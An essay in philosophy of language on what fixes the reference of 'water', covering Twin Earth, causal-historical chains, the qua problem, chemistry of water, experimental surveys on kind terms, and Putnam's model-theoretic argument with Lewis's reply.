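Syntactic markers give the word's grammatical category. Semantic markers give very general categories that speakers would find it extremely hard to give up. It is easy to imagine a tiger without stripes, for example, but much harder to imagine that tigers aren't animals. The markers and the stereotype describe what an individual speaker has mastered, but the extension doesn't. H2O is the correct extension for "water" even if nobody knows that water is H2O. The Twin Earth entry for "water" would differ only in its extension, which would be XYZ. In *What Externalism Is Not (Necessarily)*, Sakai uses stereotypes to correct a common misunderstanding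 of externalism. Externalists can accept that understanding a word involves something in the mind, as long as they don't expect it to determine the extension.

A speaker can therefore know two words with the same meaning and not realise it. "Beech" and the German "Buche" have identical entries, but a bilingual speaker who can't recognise the tree might never realise that both words refer to it. Putnam accepted this because the alternative was to leave out the extension, and then his own "elm" and "beech" would have had the same meaning.

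An AI could probably fill in the first three rows by studying Bob, but it would need samples and some chemistry to fill in the last one.

### From 1750 to Bob

For step 3, Kripke says that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. If Bob hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he starts a new chain. The sound of the name matters less. Michaelson imagines that a typo makes his parents' dog, Randy, famous as "Candy". "Candy" still refers to Randy as long as the chain leads back to the original naming.

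Suppose a London laundress in 1750 teaches her son the word "water". For her word to have a definite referent, most of what she and her neighbours call "water" must be one kind of stuff, though a few mistakes and some dirt from the Thames don't matter. Her son then has to use the word for the same stuff, but he needn't share her opinions about it or pronounce the word as she does.

In the late eighteenth century, as Sakai mentions, Henry Cavendish and others discovered that water is a compound, not an element. The chain of speakers survived this change of theory only if the chemists kept using "water" for the stuff they had always called "water". If they had decided to use it for a certain compound, whether or not that compound was what filled the rivers, they would have introduced a new word with the same spelling. They described the result as a discovery about water, which is evidence that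 they kept the word's old use.

The word then passes through teachers, textbooks and parents to Bob, who learns it in the bath. He has to intend, at least tacitly, to use it as his parents do.

Unlike a man who uses the name "Napoleon", Bob meets the referent of his word every day. If he had grown up alone beside a stream and made up a word for what was in it, he could have referred to the same liquid without any chain of speakers. His actual chain still matters because it connects his word to samples he has never seen and lets him rely on whatever other speakers have settled about which samples count as the same. Such chains also explain how people can talk about things they have had little or no contact with. This leaves open whether a chain that runs through training data could do the same for a language model.

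### Madagascar

In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), the British philosopher Gareth Evans objected that a name can change its reference even when everyone means to keep it. His example is "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard of the place from Malay or Arab sailors, misunderstood them, and thought it was a great island. He meant to use the name as the sailors did, and his readers meant to use it as he did, but it now refers to an island.

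The real history is messier, so Michaelson uses a simplified version. In that version, an unbroken chain of speakers leads from us back to the naming of a part of the mainland, and nobody ever sets out to name the island. The theory then implies that people who say "Madagascar" today are talking about a part of the mainland, which is plainly false.

The Madagascar example is puzzling because in Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt, a mistaken belief didn't change the reference. *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess, 2014) explains the difference by distinguishing *de re* beliefs and intentions, which are about a particular thing, from *de dicto* ones, which are about whatever fits some description. Someone who knows one fact about Gödel from a textbook has no independent contact with Schmidt, and only means whoever people call "Gödel". A sailor anchored off Madagascar also intends to use the name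 as others do, but he has *de re* intentions about the island in front of him too. If the two kinds of intention conflict often enough, the name may come to refer to the island.

Evans's own repair, as Sfetcu describes it in *La théorie causale de la référence de Gareth Evans*, is that a speaker usually refers to the dominant source of the information they associate with a name. That information can come from several sources, because people misidentify things and stories grow as people retell them. Evans imagines that an impostor took over Napoleon's role after Elba. Historians would still refer to the original Napoleon, because most of their information comes from him, and they would be wrong about who fought at Waterloo. But if the impostor had replaced an unknown young officer much earlier, most of their information would come from the impostor, and they would refer to him. Similarly,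 once people had explored Madagascar, most of what anyone associated with its name came from the island.

Michael Devitt, a philosopher who developed Kripke's account, looks instead at how often speakers apply a name to something they perceive, which he calls grounding the name. Devitt (1998) explains in *Historical–causal theories* that people usually ground a name in its bearer many times after they first bestow it. Speakers first grounded "Madagascar" in the mainland, but over the centuries a great many people have stood on the island and called it "Madagascar", so the original naming no longer determines what the name refers to.

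Michaelson proposes that people can name things by accident. In his version of the story, the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias is blown off course around 1500 and comes upon the island now called Madagascar, which he takes to be the "Madagascar" on his map. Dias intends only to use an existing name, but his use counts as naming the island because a lasting practice grows out of it. Similarly, Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" count as the first scat singing partly because of what other singers did afterwards. If this is right, an AI that knew every fact about Dias and his predecessors up to that moment might still be unable to say what he was referring to. Michaelson leaves open whether the referent would be indeterminate at the time or already settled by what was going to happen.

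The idea of multiple groundings fits "water" especially well because nobody ever held a naming ceremony for it. People ground the word in H2O again whenever they use it for what they drink or bathe in. If Bob mistakenly calls a glass of gin "water", he adds one bad grounding to many thousands of good ones, so his word still doesn't refer to gin. If he emigrates to Twin Earth, he is presumably wrong to call the XYZ there "water" in his first week. After forty years, when his grandchildren have learned to call XYZ "water" from him, it is much less clear that he is still making a mistake. Evans's and Devitt's accounts both suggest that the reference eventually shifts, but neither specifies when.

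### Which kind is a sample a sample of?

Bob's glass contains H2O, which is also a liquid, a compound of hydrogen, a drink, and a sample of watery stuff. When somebody points at it and says "this is water", something has to determine which of these kinds the word stands for. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to introduce the word for the sample *as* a member of one kind and not another. More groundings don't help much, because nearly every glass of H2O on Earth also contains watery stuff. Finding the dominant source of Bob's information doesn't help either, because the source is the same liquid whether "water" refers to H2O or to watery stuff. Yang (2017) argues in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* that the qua problem gives Evans's account unintuitive results even for names.

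Putnam's account already contains part of an answer. He says that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means "this liquid is water", even if she leaves out the word "liquid". This prevents the word from referring to the glass or to everything she sees, but it doesn't decide between H2O and watery stuff. For that he relies on the relation of being the same liquid, which holds between two samples if both are liquids and they agree in important physical properties. Which properties are important depends on people's interests. Normally the important property is composition, but Putnam allows that someone using XYZ as water may sometimes call it "water". He also thinks that "water" may mean the chemically pure substance in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another.

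Devitt and Kim Sterelny, in their textbook *Language and Reality* (1987), concluded that a purely causal theory couldn't solve the problem and proposed a partly descriptive one. Whoever grounds a word has to think of the sample, perhaps unconsciously, under some general description. The word then refers to something that both causes the experience and fits the description, and if nothing fits, the grounding fails. For a name, the description might be no more than "animal". For a word like "water", it might be "the liquid whose inner nature explains how this looks and behaves".

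This restores part of the descriptivist view. Both the description and the sample are needed to single out H2O, since the same description would pick out XYZ on Twin Earth. But the description uses words like "liquid" and "nature", and something has to fix what these refer to. If that is always another description, the explanation never ends. Devitt and Sterelny accepted that some words or thoughts must get their reference without descriptions, but it is hard to see which ones escape the qua problem. Another strategy is to say that some kinds are more natural than others and that words refer to the more natural ones by default.

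According to the mixed theory, whether "water" referred to H2O or to watery stuff depends on how people thought of their samples. It referred to H2O if the laundress and her neighbours cared about what explained the liquid's behaviour, and to watery stuff if they thought of it only as something to wash in. Most of them had probably never had to choose between the two, so their thoughts may have been compatible with either.

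### Newton's "mass"

A whole community, experts included, can use a word for centuries without settling what it refers to. Hartry Field, an American philosopher, argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that this happened with "mass" in Newton's physics. Newton found by pendulum experiments that a body's mass is proportional to its weight, so he could measure masses very well. But Einstein's theory of relativity contains two quantities that he might have been measuring. One is the rest mass, *m*. The other is the relativistic mass, *M*, which grows with the body's speed *v*:

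*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *c* is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, *M* exceeds *m* by only about five parts in a billion, so nobody in Newton's day could have measured the difference.

Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true of relativistic mass (*M*) but not of rest mass (*m*). He also held that a body's mass is the same however fast the observer is moving, which is true only of *m*. Both beliefs were central, and his samples were samples of both quantities, so neither his beliefs nor his samples settle which one he meant. Physicists today mostly use "mass" for rest mass, but they adopted this convention long after Newton died. It could settle what he meant only if later usage can fix the reference of earlier words, as Michaelson thinks it sometimes can for names.

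Field proposed that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted each of the two quantities. He rejected the view that it referred to nothing, because Newton said many true things with it. On Field's account, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both interpretations, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "A body with more mass takes more force to accelerate" is therefore true, whereas "momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false. "Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same for every observer" is false, because each interpretation makes one half of it false.

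An eighteenth-century student who used "mass" to mean whatever Newton meant would not have given the word a definite referent, because Newton hadn't settled on one. Bob's "water" might also lack a definite referent if neither he nor the people he learned it from settled what counts as the same stuff. An AI that used Field's method could keep both H2O and watery stuff as candidates and still judge most of what Bob says. "There's water in the kettle" is true on both interpretations when the kettle contains H2O, and false on both when it is empty. But if Bob says "this is water" beside a river of XYZ, his sentence is neither true nor false, because it is true only if "water" refers to watery stuff.

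## Does "water" refer to H2O?

Putnam took "water" to refer to H2O because the samples speakers called "water" turned out to be H2O. García-Carpintero (2026), in *Linguistic Ambiguity and Conceptual Engineering*, calls externalism about such words "by now well-established". But water is chemically more complicated than the formula H2O, and when researchers ask people about XYZ, Putnam's imagined liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical makeup, many don't share his view that it isn't water.

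### What is in the glass

A glass of pure water contains ions as well as H2O molecules. Now and then a molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to its neighbour, which leaves a hydroxide ion (OH⁻) and a hydronium ion (H3O⁺). At 25 °C only about two molecules in a billion are split this way at any moment, but a quarter of a litre still holds some fifteen million billion ions of each sort. Any large collection of H2O molecules at room temperature will produce these ions, so they aren't impurities. They give pure water its slight ability to conduct electricity.

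The atoms also vary. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, which has a neutron in its nucleus as well as a proton, and about one oxygen atom in 500 is the heavier isotope oxygen-18. Nobody would notice these isotopes in an ordinary glass of water. But heavy water, or D2O, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium, is about 11 per cent denser than ordinary water, freezes at 3.8 °C, and would eventually kill someone who drank nothing else.

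Outside laboratories, water also has other substances dissolved in it. River water typically contains roughly a tenth of a gram of salts per litre, and seawater contains about 35 grams per kilogram.

Impurities are the least serious of these problems for Putnam, because he allowed for them. The ions are a bigger problem. A liquid without them wouldn't behave like water, so "water" can't simply refer to whatever consists only of H2O molecules. Jacob McDowell's *Externalism without Essentialism* (2025) describes an answer to this problem from the philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry, who holds that water is either individual H2O molecules or the substance that forms when they come together and interact spontaneously. On this view, the ions are part of water because H2O molecules produce them.

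Joyce Havstad objected that this is too broad, since a nuclear reaction might spontaneously turn a collection of H2O molecules into neon and fluorine. Hendry could presumably exclude nuclear reactions. But Havstad's own attempt at a definition using only microscopic structure needs four alternatives, one of which covers ten or more arrangements of hydrogen-bonded molecules. She found she also had to consider chemists' aims, their working practices and accidents of history to explain what belongs to a chemical kind.

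Paul Needham, another philosopher of chemistry, prefers a test that doesn't mention molecules. Mixing two samples of the same substance at the same temperature and pressure leaves their total entropy unchanged, while mixing different substances raises it. If the test is applied strictly, H2O and D2O are different substances and ordinary water is a mixture.

In *Water is not H2O*, Michael Weisberg questions the link between chemistry and ordinary words. Externalists have often assumed that the everyday kind, water, corresponds to a chemical kind made up of all molecules with the formula H2O. Without some such assumption, chemists who investigate H2O aren't thereby discovering what an ordinary speaker's word "water" refers to.

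Hasok Chang's *Is Water H2O?* (2012) approaches the question through the history of chemistry. John Dalton gave water the formula HO, and chemists took about half a century to agree on H2O. Chang argues that the evidence during that period supported more than one reasonable system of chemistry, and that chemists would have done well to keep using several of them. He concludes that "water is H2O" is a sound result within modern chemistry but not the only legitimate way to say what water is.

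These disputes make it harder to say what "the same stuff" is, but they don't support the view that XYZ is water. XYZ doesn't meet Hendry's definition or Havstad's, and it would also fail Needham's entropy test. The disputes matter more for liquids that are nearly the same as the samples.

### Heavy water and jade

Chemists first prepared nearly pure heavy water in 1933, and it is unclear whether it was already in the extension of "water" in 1750. Its molecules contain two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, which suggests that it was. But unlike the samples people called "water" in 1750, heavy water is toxic if it replaces a large share of the water in the body.

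Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that questions like this often have no answer until speakers decide on one. The older word was vague, and people made it more precise when they learned about the new cases. They could have done so differently without getting anything wrong. On this view, chemists discovered how heavy water behaves, but they partly decided that it was water. Chemistry World's *Obvious answers with complex interpretations* makes the related point that scientists decided to classify elements by atomic number and ignore differences between isotopes.

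LaPorte also disputes Putnam's account of jade. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite arrived from Burma in quantity in the eighteenth century. According to LaPorte, they knew that the new stone was different and came to call it jade anyway. This is about as close to Twin Earth as real history gets. Putnam could reply that people who wanted jade for carving never intended the word to apply only to stone of one composition, whereas people who talk about water do intend it to apply only to a substance of one composition. That may be so, but he would then need evidence of what speakers intend by each word.

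If LaPorte is right, an AI that studied an English speaker in 1900 could know all of chemistry and everything in the speaker's brain without finding out whether his word "water" covered D2O. It would do better to report that the question was still open.

### Twin Earth without essences

An essence, here, is a property that a thing must have to belong to its kind. Kripke held that kinds have essences regardless of people's interests, and that the essence of water is being H2O. Putnam at first thought that he and Kripke agreed, but he later came to hold that water's essence is a product of how people use the word, because they have long intended a liquid to count as water only if it has the same composition as their samples. He still insisted that a scientist who visited Twin Earth ought to say that the liquid there wasn't water.

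McDowell argues that Putnam had lost his right to that verdict:

1. For Putnam, composition isn't important in itself. It is important because it explains why substances behave as they do.
2. Putnam treats Twin Earth as something that scientists might find in the actual universe, not as a world with different laws of nature.
3. Chemists can calculate water's viscosity, specific heat, refractive index and much else from its molecular make-up. The philosopher Erik Curiel concludes that if some other stuff shared all of these properties, the quantum theory of chemistry would be wrong.
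4. So scientists who found XYZ would have reason to doubt that composition explains behaviour.
5. They would then have lost their reason for calling XYZ a different substance.

McDowell thinks there might be no fact about what the scientists should say, and he doesn't infer that XYZ would be water. He compares the scientists to J. L. Austin's birdwatcher, who has made sure that a bird is a goldfinch and then hears it quote Virginia Woolf. The argument doesn't work against Kripke's version of the story, because Kripke doesn't treat composition as important only for what it explains. But McDowell finds no support for Kripke's essences in the way scientists classify things.

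The argument works against a perfect duplicate of water, but Putnam didn't need one. He supposed only that people couldn't tell the two liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures. In his story, chemists eventually do tell them apart, so the liquids must behave differently in some test. A compound that only poured, tasted and quenched thirst like water would astonish chemists, but they could keep quantum mechanics and still explain the differences between the liquids by their composition.

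McDowell's other objection is harder to avoid. Putnam needed a single relation of being the same substance. For example, when Avrum Stroll argued that if water is H2O and ice is H2O, then water is ice, Putnam could use this relation to reply that they are the same substance. But McDowell points out that whether they count as the same depends on the theory. Chemists count ice and liquid water as the same, while the standard theory of how fluids flow puts them in different classes. Somebody has to choose chemistry as the relevant science, and if that choice depends on interests, Bob's interests might lead to a different one.

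Putnam believed that people already intended to track composition long before modern chemistry, and that Aristotle referred to water although he thought it was an element. McDowell cites evidence against this from the historian G. E. R. Lloyd. Aristotle reported heating wine and apparently called the condensed vapour "water", just as he did with condensed vapour from seawater. The liquid from the wine would have been weakly alcoholic. Putnam could say that Aristotle made a mistake, as Archimedes would have if he had called false gold "gold", but Lloyd thinks this explanation reads a modern idea of chemical purity into Aristotle.

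### Tea from the tap

The linguist Noam Chomsky used a simpler case in his essay *Language and Nature* (1995). If someone fills a cup from the tap and dips a tea bag in it, it becomes a cup of tea. But if tea has been dumped in the reservoir, perhaps as a new kind of purifier, a cup filled from the tap contains water, even if a chemist couldn't distinguish its contents from the tea in the first cup. Whether a liquid counts as water therefore depends on where it comes from and what people want it for, as well as on what is in it.

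Chomsky concluded that people use words to refer to things, but the words themselves don't refer. In his view, there is no relation between "water" and some class of stuff in the world for a science of language to study.

The tea example doesn't show that "water" has no extension, because a word can be true of a class that depends on human interests. Weeds are plants that people don't want where they are growing, and "weed" is still true of the dandelions in Bob's lawn. If the example works, it shows that the extension of "water" isn't a chemical kind. To show that the word has no extension, Chomsky would also have to show that its use varies too much from one occasion to the next for any general account of what it is true of.

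The psychologist Barbara Malt tested the chemical view in 1994 by asking people to estimate how much H2O various liquids contain. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020) that her participants estimated that tea was 91 per cent H2O and salt water 83 per cent, though they would call only the salt water "water". The percentage of H2O therefore can't determine which liquids people call water.

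Barbara Abbott replied that tea and coffee are water with impurities, and that people say "tea" and "coffee" because those names are more informative. But if that were right, calling a cup of tea "water" should sound true but unhelpful, like calling a dog "an animal", and instead it sounds false.

Malt suspected that chemists might think differently. In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) reran versions of her experiments with Italian chemists and laypeople. 45 laypeople and 46 chemists each estimated the percentage of H2O in either liquids that people call water or similar liquids that they don't. For the liquids called water, laypeople's estimates averaged 69 per cent and chemists' 96 per cent. For the other liquids, which included drinks such as tea, the averages were 51 and 68 per cent, while the true average was about 76 per cent.

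Separate groups rated how typical each example of water was and how central it was to human life. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 among laypeople and 0.80 among chemists), but neither group's typicality ratings correlated significantly with the estimates of H2O. When Mazzuca and colleagues asked whether sentences were acceptable, both groups were equally willing to call the examples "a type of water", but the chemists were more willing to accept that the same examples were "only partly water". Chemists seem to have a stricter use of the word alongside the everyday one.

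The typicality ratings are weak evidence about extension. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but both are birds. The tea and seawater cases also suggest only that containing plenty of H2O isn't *sufficient* for being water. They don't show whether it is *necessary*, which is the question Twin Earth raises, since XYZ contains no H2O.

### Asking people about Twin Earth

Tobia and colleagues put that question to 600 people online, using Twin Earth stories that another researcher, Pam Corcoran, had written for a different purpose. Each participant read about a liquid, a metal or an animal whose inner nature differed from that of water, gold or tigers. In Corcoran's stories it had all the familiar outward features, and in a second set of stories it had none of them. Participants then chose between three statements: it is water, it isn't water, or there is a sense in which it is water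 but ultimately also a sense in which it is "not truly water at all". The results cover the 391 people who correctly answered two comprehension questions about the story.

| Looks the same, different inner nature | Both senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Of those who read about a liquid that also lacked water's outward features, 81 per cent said flatly that it wasn't water. Appearance therefore made a large difference, although on Putnam's account it should have made none.

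In a follow-up, 182 people rated their agreement with each half of the "both senses" statement on a scale from 1 to 7. When the thing looked the same, agreement averaged 4.73 with the claim that it was a member of the kind and 4.39 with the claim that it wasn't, both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

Context also affected people's answers. Another 456 participants rated how strongly they agreed that the liquid, metal or animal was a member of the kind. Some first read about a rule that made the question matter, and others read about no rule. Those who read that a university must provide students with water for a science test were less inclined to call XYZ water than those who read that a town bans unapproved home pools of water. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern with genetically modified salmon, among 150 people online and 193 graduate students. Nearly all the graduate students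 were from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness or lack of education probably doesn't explain the pattern.

They think that people have two separate criteria for water, one based on outward features and the other on inner nature. The word might then have two related senses, as "book" can mean a physical object or the work printed in it. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon defend the similar view that kind terms sometimes take a causal-historical reading and sometimes a descriptive one, depending on the conversation. One of their stories is about the catoblepas, a beast that old writers described fancifully after encounters with wildebeest. People agreed more readily that catoblepas are wildebeest than that catoblepas exist. This would be odd if the word had only one reading, since wildebeest exist.

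Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that the "both senses" statement can be interpreted in other ways. People might agree that there is "a sense in which" XYZ is water because they could loosely call it water, as they might call a toy duck a duck. They might also mean that XYZ is a borderline case of water, as a man of five foot eleven might be a borderline case of being tall. And because the statement ends with the claim that XYZ isn't truly water, someone who mostly agreed with Putnam might still choose it.

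Jussi Haukioja and his collaborators have found evidence on both sides. In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä described three experiments in which ordinary speakers relied on both appearance and underlying nature. The speakers' judgments were also gradual, depending on how similar a new sample was to the standard ones, which is a problem for any theory on which a liquid either is or isn't the same stuff. But for *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), Haukioja, Toorman, Baggio and Jylkkä gave stories of this kind to 600 people, using three different sets of questions. The answers didn't support the ambiguity view and were consistent with underlying essence being the only criterion.

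Answers also vary between countries. Edouard Machery and colleagues told people in ten countries about a newly discovered substance that looks, smells and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical structure. Mazzuca and colleagues report that Indonesian and Indian participants gave fewer essentialist answers than Americans did, and that people with more education gave more of them. Chemistry lessons may be part of why people share Putnam's verdict.

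### Gödel in Hong Kong

The first well-known survey of this kind was about names. Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2004) told Kripke's story of Gödel and Schmidt to about forty students at Rutgers University in the United States and a similar number at the University of Hong Kong. They asked who a man is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel", knowing only that "Gödel" proved the theorem. About two thirds of the American participants gave Kripke's answer, that he is talking about the man who stole the proof, compared with about a third of the Chinese participants.

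Researchers repeated the study often enough for a meta-analysis to appear in 2021. Toorman and Haukioja write in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style* that the results mostly seem to replicate, except in a study by Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot. They add that one team claims to have found the cultural difference in children. The variation within each group may be as troubling as the difference between the groups. If about a third of American students disagree with Kripke, either they use names differently from their classmates or the question doesn't measure how names refer.

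Toorman and Haukioja distrust the question because the story says that Gödel stole the proof, and participants might just repeat that. A descriptivist could also explain the supposedly Kripkean answer, because participants now associate "the man who stole the proof" with the name. To check, Toorman and Haukioja rewrote several stories with words for tools and games in place of names. In one, students hear only that an instrument called a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, when these instruments actually measure the spectrum of light. Participants then judge whether it is true that a magnometer can measure the spectrum of light. "True" corresponds to the answer that earlier researchers counted in favour of Kripke, but most people would expect the reference of a word for a tool to depend on the tool's function rather than on a causal chain.

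In the main experiment, 1,193 British participants each read one story, and 150 of them failed an attention check. Between 71 and 95 per cent of answers to the original stories about names were "causal-historical", as were a clear majority of answers to ten of the twelve rewritten stories. A third experiment tested whether 103 people held a causal theory of tool and game words. It described, for example, a new device that measured magnetic fields using helium instead of copper coils. Sixty per cent called it a magnometer, and for the other four words tested this way, between 78 and 98 per cent agreed that the word applied to the new version. The participants evidently didn't think that such words refer to whatever shares the materials or structure of the original samples.

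This damages the method, though perhaps not equally in every version. In the 2004 story, 74 per cent gave Kripke's answer about the name, against 49 per cent for the tool and 31 per cent for the game, so people did treat the name differently there. Toorman and Haukioja answer that a single story may have accidental features and that the overall pattern is what matters, but the oldest version of the test seems less damaged than the later ones.

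### Can a survey reveal what a word refers to?

Some philosophers think even a flawless survey would test the wrong thing. Genoveva Martí argued in 2009 that asking people whom a speaker is talking about reveals their theories of reference, not how they use names. People can speak grammatical English but explain its grammar badly, and they might be just as bad at explaining whom their words refer to. Machery and two colleagues responded by asking participants whether a sentence containing the name was true, which requires them to use the name themselves, and got similar answers.

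Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, also want to test theories against usage. They would rather have participants produce sentences with the word than ask for their intuitions about it. They doubt that any single theory fits every kind term. Some of their participants contradicted themselves, which is a reason not to read too much into anyone's answer to one question.

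Max Deutsch has argued that philosophers never relied on such intuitions, because they give reasons for their verdicts. That is partly true of Putnam. But one of his reasons was itself a claim about English speakers, that they intend "water" to cover whatever is the same liquid as their samples. If most of them have no such intention, he can't use it to explain why XYZ isn't water. Other philosophers have said that ordinary people share Putnam's judgment, which a survey can check.

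Cohnitz and Haukioja, in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, accept that such evidence could matter but think the experiments so far can't decide whether externalism is true. It isn't clear what kind of variation would count against it. Externalists expect people to apply the same word to different things by mistake, as Putnam might if he called a beech an "elm".

This defence works less well for the Twin Earth surveys. Unlike someone in 1750, the participants knew that the liquid wasn't H2O, because they had read so, and some still thought that the word "water" applied to it, at least in one sense. If what speakers would say once they know the facts helps to fix what they mean, these answers are evidence about reference. In *Intuitions, Externalism, and Conceptual Analysis*, Haukioja questions the common view that people can't learn anything substantial about what fixes a kind term's reference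 by reflecting on it. If he is right, Bob's judgments about such cases deserve some weight too.

Bob's answers deserve more weight if he has had time to think. A participant who clicks on one of three statements after a short story hasn't faced a chemist's objections or noticed that she gave a different answer about the pool. With Bob's cooperation, an AI could ask him about XYZ in a chemistry lesson and again beside a paddling pool, and then show him both answers. If he withdrew one as a mistake, that would suggest that he applies a single standard for what counts as "water". If he saw no conflict and said that it depends on what the water is for, he probably uses "water" in two senses, only one of which refers to H2O.

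## What rules out other referents that fit the same use?

H2O and watery stuff are both sensible candidates for the referent of "water". Philosophers have found much stranger ones that fit everything Bob says just as well, including some that contain no water. Any account of reference has to explain why his word doesn't refer to one of those.

In Quine's 1960 example, a linguist is learning a language nobody has translated before. She notices that its speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and brief stages in a rabbit's life, so she can't tell by pointing which of these the word refers to. She might point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she needs their word for "same" to ask this, and if that word means "part of the same animal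 as", they will say yes even if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts. Bob's "water" might likewise refer to momentary stages of water.

Kripke's example, from 1982, is about arithmetic. Suppose Bob has never added numbers as large as 57. He presumably means addition by "plus", but all his sums also fit a function that Kripke calls "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. The right answer to "68 plus 57" is 125 if Bob means addition, and 5 if he means quus. Saying that Bob would answer 125 doesn't help much, because someone who means addition might still be disposed to get a particular sum wrong. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, describes a version in which the two functions differ only for numbers so large that nobody could even write them down. Similarly, "water" might refer to H2O everywhere Bob could ever travel,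 and to XYZ beyond that.

If Bob had unlimited time and never made reasoning errors, his dispositions might cover every sum and every distant lake, which would rule out quus. But as Sud points out, Putnam's argument would still work, because the rival interpretations it uses agree on which sentences in the language are true.

### Reassigning every word

Putnam first presented the full argument in public in December 1976, according to Button's *The Limits of Realism* (2013). Several versions use theorems of mathematical logic, but the simplest only requires shuffling the objects that words refer to.

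Suppose the world contains just a lake, a rock and a cat, which Bob's language names "Windermere", "Pebble" and "Tibbles". His language also has the expressions "is water", "can be picked up" and "drinks from". Now suppose we change what all of Bob's words refer to or are true of, by replacing the lake with the rock, the rock with the cat, and the cat with the lake.

| Bob's expression | Ordinary assignment | Shuffled assignment |
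|---|---|---|
| "Windermere" | the lake | the rock |
| "Pebble" | the rock | the cat |
| "Tibbles" | the cat | the lake |
| "is water" | the lake | the rock |
| "can be picked up" | the rock, the cat | the cat, the lake |
| "drinks from" | the cat to the lake | the lake to the rock |

The last row gives the one pair of things that "drinks from" relates, in order. Each of Bob's sentences keeps its truth value:

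| Bob's sentence | Ordinary assignment | Shuffled assignment | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Windermere is water" | "is water" is true of the lake | "is water" is true of the rock | true |
| "Pebble is water" | "is water" isn't true of the rock | "is water" isn't true of the cat | false |
| "Tibbles drinks from Windermere" | "drinks from" relates the cat to the lake | "drinks from" relates the lake to the rock | true |
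| "Something that is water can be picked up" | the only thing that is water is the lake, and "can be picked up" isn't true of it | the only thing that is water is the rock, and "can be picked up" isn't true of it | false |

The method works for any sentence, however many objects, names or predicates there are. If π(*x*) is whatever replaces *x* in the shuffle, a name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and a predicate is now true of π(*x*) exactly when it was true of *x* before. So "*n* is *F*" is true after the shuffle exactly when it was true before. Sentences built with "not" or "and" also keep their truth values, because those depend only on the truth of their parts. So do sentences with "something" or "everything", because these words still range over the same objects.

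Williams (2011) explains in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* that a shuffled interpretation can preserve every sentence's truth conditions as well as its actual truth value, so that each sentence would be true in exactly the same circumstances as before. An AI could therefore know the conditions under which each of Bob's sentences would be true and still interpret his "water" as referring to a rock.

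Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, extends the argument to what people can observe. He first assumes that words such as "red" and "touches" apply correctly to everything humans could see or feel, and shows that this still doesn't settle what other words refer to. He then assumes only that a theory correctly predicts people's sensations, in which case what even "cat" and "dog" refer to varies between acceptable interpretations.

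If an interpretation only has to make a theory true, one will exist for any consistent theory, as long as the world contains enough things. Putnam didn't believe that people might therefore be talking about rocks when they say "water". Button stresses that he meant the argument as a refutation of what he called metaphysical realism, on which a theory might pass every test that people could ever apply and still be false. Putnam concluded that it is a mistake to describe the whole use of a language and then ask what its words refer to. He thought that understanding a language consists in knowing how to verify its sentences, which makes it trivial that "cat" refers to cats. On this view, an interpretation that swaps cats and dogs is wrong because we don't intend "cat" to refer to dogs.

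This helps Bob more than the AI. Bob can say in his own language that "water" refers to water, but the AI still has to determine whether that includes XYZ.

### "Just more theory"

Lakes cause people to say "water" and rocks generally don't, but Putnam later argued that the causal account of reference, which he had helped develop, couldn't rule out other referents that fit the same use. He and Kripke had assumed that people could single things out and name them. They hadn't explained how a word, or even a pointing finger, comes to have a definite referent.

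Putnam objects that the causal reply adds one more sentence to the theory. Suppose Bob's utterances of "water" are a fourth object in the small world, and the shuffle leaves them where they are. Bob accepts the sentence "Windermere causes my utterances of 'water'". On the shuffled assignment, "Windermere" refers to the rock, and "causes" refers to some relation other than causation that holds between the rock and his utterances. The sentence is still true. If Bob adds "a word refers to what causes people to use it", we can reassign "refers" too. So on Putnam's view the causal theory of reference is just more theory, and has as many interpretations as the rest of the theory.

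Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answers that this misunderstands what a constraint is. The referents that the correct interpretation assigns must actually cause people to use the words. It isn't enough for the interpretation to make a sentence about causation true. In the example, the rock doesn't cause Bob's utterances, whatever his word "causes" refers to, so the shuffled assignment fails. Lewis credits Devitt with making this reply earlier.

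Putnam could still ask how the word "cause" in Lewis's reply gets its own referent. Lewis grants that nobody can win this kind of argument, because the sceptic can question the reference of the words in any answer. But the answer might still be correct, and the constraint it describes might be what gives its words their reference. Lewis thinks the objection is tempting because people tend to assume that speakers make a theory of reference true by somehow deciding that it should be. If they did, any constraint would just be something else that speakers say or think, and they could not fix its interpretation either. Lewis concludes that what speakers say and think doesn't settle what they refer to, or even how that gets settled.

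I think Lewis's reply succeeds.

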